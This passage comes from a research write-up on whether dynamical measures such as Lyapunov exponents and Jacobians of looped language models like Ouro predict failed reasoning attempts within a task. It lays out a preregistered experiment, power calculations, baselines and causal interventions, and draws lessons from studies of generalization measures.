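A second probe, trained differently on the same internal states, tended to rank these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. When a lost attempt was compared with a near miss, the first probe scored the lost attempt higher 76% of the time, and the second only 40%. The probes differed in several ways besides their labels, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, but it shows that how a probe ranks failures can depend on how researchers train it.

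Finding the step where an attempt was lost was harder still. In the smaller model, a probe trained to find that step never beat, in ten training runs, a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the answer. The rule does well because these steps usually come late, at a median of 70% of the way through. Averaging five probes beat the rule in one of two versions of the training, so the states probably contain some information about the step. The labels are noisy because they are based on only 4 to 16 continuations from each point.

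### Jacobians and reachable sets within one task

None of these within-task tests used a Jacobian, a Lyapunov exponent or the size of a reachable set. The main tests of related measures in language models did not compare right and wrong answers to the same question. They include the tests of HeadEntropy and of Zeng and colleagues' HalluGuard score, and the disturbed runs of Jaca and colleagues.

Huang, Geng and Kolter still come closest, by choosing the most settled of several attempts at a Sudoku. They say this should work when every state that attracts the model (an attractor) gives the right answer, because failed attempts are then the ones that have not settled, and the distance moved per loop separates them from successes. When right and wrong attractors coexist, failed attempts can settle as firmly as successful ones. A single model could therefore have a within-task AUROC near 1 on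 one puzzle and near 0.5 on another, and an average over puzzles would hide the difference.

The Tiny Recursive Model also has wrong fixed points, like those Ren and Liu found in HRM. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined failed attempts by the model on very hard Sudokus. In one, a further step changed the state by only about one part in four million. Some of the wrong states they examined had an estimated spectral radius below 1. Adding random noise to the final state of a failed attempt never led to a solution at any noise level they tried, although adding noise to the starting state sometimes did. The model also sometimes gave the right answer while its state was still changing. Even so, a spectral radius below 1 might be more common among successful attempts than among failed ones at the same puzzle.

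Another problem with reachable sets is that knowing exactly which answers a model could still reach would not identify near misses as failures. In the attempts that Subhnil and colleagues classed as near misses, the right answer was still within reach late in the reasoning, but the model gave a wrong one. A useful measure would also have to estimate how likely the model was to reach each answer.

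## What experiment would show that a link holds?

To show convincingly that a link holds, researchers would need to choose a measure in advance and show that it separates failed from successful attempts at the same task better than signals that take less compute. They would then need to change the dynamics and check that the predicted failure mode changes while other failures stay the same. Nobody appears to have done this for a Jacobian. The looped language model Ouro is a good candidate because its weights are public, it has only 1.4 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues found that extra loops lower its accuracy on grade-school maths.

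### One claim, one failure mode, one measure

If the link holds, then when Ouro tries the same problem several times, it should fail more often on the attempts in which small changes to its state grow fastest from loop to loop.

In this failure mode, Ouro loses a right answer because it runs extra loops. To isolate it, a researcher first has Ouro attempt each problem ten times with four loops per token, and keeps the problems it solves at least nine times. Ouro then makes ten new attempts at each of these with eight loops. If Ouro fails a problem once in ten attempts with four loops and five times in ten with eight, the extra loops cause about four in five of the failures with eight. For comparison, the researcher collects ordinary failures, such as misread questions and arithmetic slips, from problems with mixed results at four loops.

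The measure is the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent over loops 5 to 8, which power iteration on the product of the four loops' Jacobians provides. For attempts written with four loops, one can replay the text with eight to get the same measure. Several choices have to be final before anyone looks at the outcomes:

| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State | The looped block's vector for the latest token, with stored results for earlier tokens held fixed | The Jacobian stays small enough to handle |
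| Coordinates | Each number divided by its usual spread over 1,000 unrelated texts | Singular values depend on units |
| Position | Average over every fourth token from 36 to 64 | A monitor can't locate a fraction of a run that is still going |
| Direction | A larger exponent means higher risk | Choosing afterwards could turn an AUROC of 0.45 into 0.55 |

Running 20 rounds of power iteration at each of the eight tokens takes 320 passes through four loops per attempt, roughly as much computation as writing a few hundred tokens.

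The plan should entirely exclude any attempt that ends before token 64 and report how many of the excluded attempts were right and wrong, because short attempts may fail more or less often than long ones. Bulut used a similar rule to exclude 15 of 178 runs because they ended before token 512. In his later exploratory tests, the number of test runs fell from 34 at token 128 to 13 at token 2,048, so the results at different positions describe different sets of runs.

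A public registry with dates is the best place for the plan. Viakhirev and colleagues committed theirs to version control before each set of runs, but without an outside timestamp. They still held to it when a higher learning rate turned out to raise accuracy on harder Sudokus from 0.34 to 0.42, and kept 0.34 as their main result.

### Checking the estimator

Nobody knows the true exponents of Ouro, so a programming error could easily go unnoticed. The same code should first run on systems with known exponents. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), it should give an exponent of 0.17 over four steps and approach −0.69 over many. For the chaotic rule $x \to 4x(1-x)$, the long-run exponent is log 2, or about +0.69, and for any rotation it is zero.

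One can compare a Jacobian-vector product from automatic differentiation with the difference between two runs of Ouro itself that start from slightly different states. Both calculations need 32-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit format in which language models often run keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding error could be larger than a small difference between the runs.

The statistical code needs its own check. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested theirs on a feature that encoded the outcome, which gave an AUROC of 1.000, and then on random noise and shuffled labels, which gave values close to 0.5. Without the test on the encoded outcome, an AUROC near 0.5 could mean that the code is broken.

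### How many attempts are enough

Even a useless measure will rarely score exactly 0.5. If task $u$ has $F_u$ failures and $S_u$ successes, the within-task AUROC of a useless measure varies by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_u F_u S_u (F_u + S_u + 1)/12}}{\sum_u F_u S_u}.$$

To pass a test at the 5% level, the measured AUROC must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. For an 80% chance of passing, the true AUROC must be another 0.84 standard errors away, so the smallest AUROC above 0.5 that the experiment can reliably detect is $0.5 + 2.80\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error.

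For 200 tasks with five failures and five successes each, the sum of $F_uS_u$ is 200 × 25 = 5,000. The numerator is the square root of 5,000 × 11/12, or 67.7. Dividing by 5,000 gives a standard error of 0.0135 and a detectable AUROC of 0.538. Other designs compare as follows:

| Tasks with both outcomes | Failures and successes per task | Standard error | Detectable AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 and 5 | 0.0135 | 0.538 |
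| 200 | 1 and 9 | 0.0226 | 0.563 |
| 50 | 10 and 10 | 0.0187 | 0.552 |
| 50 | 5 and 5 | 0.0271 | 0.576 |
| 4 | 5 and 5 | 0.0957 | 0.768 |

Getting 200 usable tasks requires starting with many more. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of failing, ten attempts will include both a success and a failure only 40% of the time. In one dataset used by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, 203 of 500 tasks had mixed results after ten attempts each, and only 142 remained after they excluded runs too long for their memory limit. The standard error of the AUROC was 0.0193, and the smallest detectable AUROC was 0.554.

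The formula assumes that the measure is useless on every task, so it gives about the same precision for 1,000 attempts whether they cover 50 tasks or 100. If the measure works on some tasks and not on others, the average also depends on which tasks are in the sample. For Bulut's 22 problems with 256 attempts each, the formula would give a standard error of 0.008 if every problem had the same number of failures. When he resampled whole problems, the 95% interval was 0.481 to 0.562, which implies a standard error of about 0.021. Adding tasks therefore usually improves precision more than adding attempts per task, and the confidence interval should come from resampling tasks.

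The plan should also say which effects are too small to matter. Bulut set no such limit, so failing to detect a gain in his main test could not show that there was none. Suppose the limit is an AUROC of 0.55 and the measured AUROC is exactly 0.50. With 200 balanced tasks, the 95% interval extends to about 0.527, which rules out an effect of 0.55. With 50 tasks, it extends to about 0.553, so an effect of 0.55 can't be ruled out.

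A pilot study would need little compute because it could reuse existing answers. The repeated maths answers that Bulut analysed are public, as are the weights of the model that wrote them. Researchers could run those answers back through the model and compute layer-to-layer Jacobians, although they couldn't test the effect of extra loops with an ordinary language model.

### Simpler predictors to compare with

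An AUROC above 0.5 within tasks rules out difficulty as the explanation, but not output confidence or information that anyone could get from the text. Comparing the exponent with a series of simpler predictors can rule these out too:

| Predictor | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | How often the model fails the problem, with the same score for every attempt |
| Progress | Lines and equations written by token 64, and whether an answer has already appeared |
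| Confidence | Average token entropy, and the gap between the two most likely tokens |
| Text | A classifier trained on the first 64 tokens |
| Movement | The length of the state vector, and how far the state moves in loop 8 |
| Linear probe | The state vector at token 64 |

The difficulty predictor is included only to show how high a pooled AUROC could be without any information about the attempt. It can't help within tasks, and neither can token count, because every attempt has the same length at token 64. The progress predictor is therefore the fair form of the length baseline, since an attempt that has already stated an answer by then may be rushed. The movement predictor uses only the states, so it tests whether the derivatives are necessary.

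The decisive test compares a model that uses all these predictors with one that also uses the exponent. Conditional logistic regression suits this well. It learns weights that give a failed attempt a higher score than successful attempts at the same task, and anything constant within a task cancels out. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a model of this kind on coding agents' runs, and its AUROC was still only 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. The experiment should fit the weights on one set of problems and compute the AUROCs on another. Resampling the test problems and computing both AUROCs on each resample gives a confidence interval for the gain.

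### Many measures and few failures

Researchers will be tempted to try several exponents, layers and token positions and report the best. If someone tries 60 independent measures that are all useless, the best will typically score about 0.53 with 200 balanced tasks, 0.56 with 50 and 0.72 with four. A high AUROC from a few dozen failures may therefore result only from trying many measures.

The cleanest remedy is to search on one set of tasks, choose a single measure, and test it once on the rest. If the final test must include several measures, the Holm correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. With 60 measures, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-values can be computed by shuffling the outcomes within each task many times and counting how often the shuffled data give an AUROC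 at least as far from 0.5 as the real data do. The correction reduces statistical power somewhat. With 60 measures and 200 balanced tasks, the AUROC needed for the smallest p-value to pass reliably rises from 0.538 to about 0.557.

Results from only a few trained networks mislead in the same way. Viakhirev and colleagues first trained five networks on addition problems with short runs of carries, and one of them solved 88% of problems with runs of 16. When they trained 25 networks, the average on those longer problems was 6%.

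### What earlier work on trained networks got wrong

A claim about which trained model will fail needs a different experiment, and research on generalisation offers a useful precedent. Researchers in that field study why the gap between error on training data and error on new data is larger for some networks than for others, and they have proposed dozens of measures to predict this gap.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 generalization measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width and learning rate, with three settings for each. They stopped training every network at nearly the same training loss, because otherwise that loss alone could predict the gap between training and test accuracy. Their basic score was Kendall's rank correlation, the share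 of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly.

A high correlation over all pairs of networks was easy to get. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that uses only a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random. Its correlation was 0.362, close to the 0.373 of the path norm, one of the better real measures. They then compared only networks that differed in a single training choice and averaged the results over the seven choices. The path norm's correlation fell to 0.311, while the depth-only measure's fell to 0.11. Pooling networks of different depths had hidden this difference between the measures, much as pooling attempts at different tasks does.

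A measure directly relevant to Jacobians, based on the product of the layers' largest singular values, had a correlation of −0.537 with the generalization gap, and the correlation was negative for each of the seven choices. Theory had suggested that larger values mean a larger gap, so anyone who had used theory to fix the direction in advance would have ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

Averaging over training choices can still hide failures. A measure that always predicts the right direction in nine comparisons and always the wrong one in the tenth has an average error of only 10%. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore proposed judging a measure by its worst comparison (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). Each comparison was between two settings that differed in one training choice, with ten networks trained at each setting. Each of the 24 measures they tested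 was wrong about every pair of networks in at least one comparison.

They also discarded comparisons in which the two settings gave almost the same error, since ranking them would mostly mean predicting noise. For changes in width, this left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons. Jiang and colleagues didn't filter comparisons this way, which is one reason the two studies' scores are hard to compare.

The worst-case test is the right one for a measure that someone claims is general, though few useful tools would pass it over every possible change. For a narrower claim, researchers can set the range of models in advance and apply the test only within that range.

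Later studies give more reasons to vary the training method. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the same image classifier with two common optimisers and two learning rates. The test error barely changed, but the path norm changed by several orders of magnitude and followed a different trend as the training set grew. Sharpness, which measures how much a small change to the weights raises the loss, was among the best measures in the study by Jiang and colleagues. But in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), it had a strong negative correlation with the gap when the language model GPT-2 was trained with the optimiser AdamW.

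### Testing the claim about trained models

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses a sensible design. It fixes the dataset, architecture and training algorithm, varies other settings, and keeps only well-trained networks. It then repeats the analysis in other setups and on pooled networks.

The same process could be repeated with small looped networks. Three settings each for learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and number of training loops give 81 configurations, and five random seeds per configuration give 405 networks per architecture. The outcome would be how much accuracy each network loses when it runs for eight times as many loops as in training. A rule set beforehand should exclude networks that never learned the task, because they have no learned accuracy to lose.

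If the outcomes of networks with the same configuration have a correlation of 0.7, five seeds provide as much evidence as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent networks, and all 405 networks provide as much as about 107. The analysis should therefore resample configurations rather than individual networks. The researchers would choose the measure, its direction and any threshold using three architectures, then test them once on a fourth. The baselines should include accuracy on the training problems, which Viakhirev and colleagues found predicted success on harder problems as well as any exponent did.

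### Changing the dynamics on purpose

To show that the exponent affects failure and doesn't just predict it, an experiment has to change the dynamics without changing the model's ordinary ability.

A first test on Ouro, which needs no training, is to run the first four loops as usual and replace the next four with eight half-steps. Each half-step changes the state half as much as a full loop would. Accuracy after the fourth loop can't change, because the first four loops are the same. Half-steps quickly shrink a disturbance that flips sign and grows slightly in each full loop. But a disturbance that grows by a factor of 1.1 per loop without flipping reaches about 1.5 times its size over either four full loops or eight half-steps. This damping would therefore show whether oscillation causes the accuracy losses, but it can't remove steady drift.

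A broader test requires extra training. Removing and adding a single training term gave the best causal evidence in small looped networks, and a similar design could compare three versions of Ouro. All three would get the same data and the same variation in the number of loops, because Yang and colleagues changed the loops and the penalty together. If the exponent affects this failure mode, the versions should differ from the original model as follows, apart from any effect of the shared training:

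| Version | Penalty during extra training | Exponent | Failures from extra loops | Ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Same | Same | Same |
| State | Movement of the state between loops | Lower | Fewer | Same |
| Output only | Change in token probabilities between loops | Same | Same | Same |

The comparison needs the output-only version because a penalty on movement also discourages the answer from changing. If both versions helped equally, a steadier output could explain the benefit without any change in the dynamics. The test has to use more loops than the training did, for instance 16 after training with up to eight, because a model trained to keep its output constant for eight loops may do so however its state changes. If the output-only penalty also lowers the exponent, the comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from the steadier output or the changed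 dynamics.

The versions should match in accuracy at four loops, and the researchers should decide when to stop training based only on that accuracy. They also need to test several penalty strengths. On Sudoku, Viakhirev and colleagues found that penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.05 worked about equally well, while 0.2 cut accuracy on harder puzzles from over 0.3 to between 0.05 and 0.16. When they applied their fixed-point penalty alone to the much larger Huginn, the model gave the same answer to every input at every strength they tried. Such a model is perfectly stable and would lose no right answers, but only because it gets almost none right to begin with.

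### Why penalising a measure can ruin it as a signal

A measure may predict failure well until someone trains a model to improve that measure. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with support vector machines, which separate two classes using the smallest weights that keep every training example at a required score. Small weights are then associated with a wide margin between the classes and few errors on new data. But multiplying all the weights by ten after training changes none of the predictions. The size of the weights predicted errors because of how training had produced the weights, but did not itself affect errors.

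The largest singular value has the same weakness, because it depends on the units of the state. Training under a penalty could lower it by rescaling the state, without changing the system's behaviour. Viakhirev and colleagues used a fixed-point term that included a learned factor controlling the size of each update. A network could have lowered the penalty by shrinking that factor towards zero, but they checked that their trained networks had not done so. In the Ouro experiment, researchers could guard against such shortcuts by also recording quantities that the penalty doesn't include, such as how far random disturbances spread by loop 16.

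A penalty on the exponent can also remove the variation that made prediction possible. If every attempt has an exponent near −0.1, the remaining differences are mostly estimation error, and the AUROC falls towards 0.5 even if the exponent caused the original failures. Researchers should therefore test prediction on the original model, and test causation by comparing failure rates between the models with and without the penalty.

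If a penalty on the measure brings no improvement, that is also weak evidence against a link. Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty may make training harder in other ways, or the optimiser may already have been keeping the measure low.

### Results that would count against each hypothesis

Testing Ouro alone can't confirm the hypothesis that *one general scalar predicts failure across systems*, so researchers would have to repeat the test on the other classes of system. The hypothesis fails if the whole interval for within-task AUROC lies below the limit of 0.55 in any class, even if the average over the classes is high. If the whole interval lies below 0.5, the failures in that class tend to be the more stable attempts.

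*Particular measures predict particular failure modes.* If this is true, the exponent should predict failures from extra loops better than it predicts ordinary failures. With 200 balanced tasks for each kind of failure, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in AUROC of about 0.054. Equal AUROCs would count against this pairing, and so would an intervention that lowers the exponent without reducing the losses. If all kinds of failure became less common, the extra training probably improved the model in general. One failed pairing doesn't refute the hypothesis for other pairings, but a researcher who keeps trying new ones has to correct for multiple tests across all of them.

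*Apparent prediction mostly reflects difficulty or confidence.* It would count against this hypothesis if adding the exponent to the confidence predictor clearly improved prediction within tasks, on problems not used in training. The hypothesis would gain support if the exponent scored 0.60 alone but added less than 0.01 to the confidence predictor's score. A text classifier or linear probe that matched the exponent would not support the hypothesis, because both can pick up how an attempt is going. A match would only mean that the exponent is unnecessary for the prediction. An interval from 0.48 to 0.60 for the exponent alone would count against none of the three hypotheses, and the next step would be to add more tasks.
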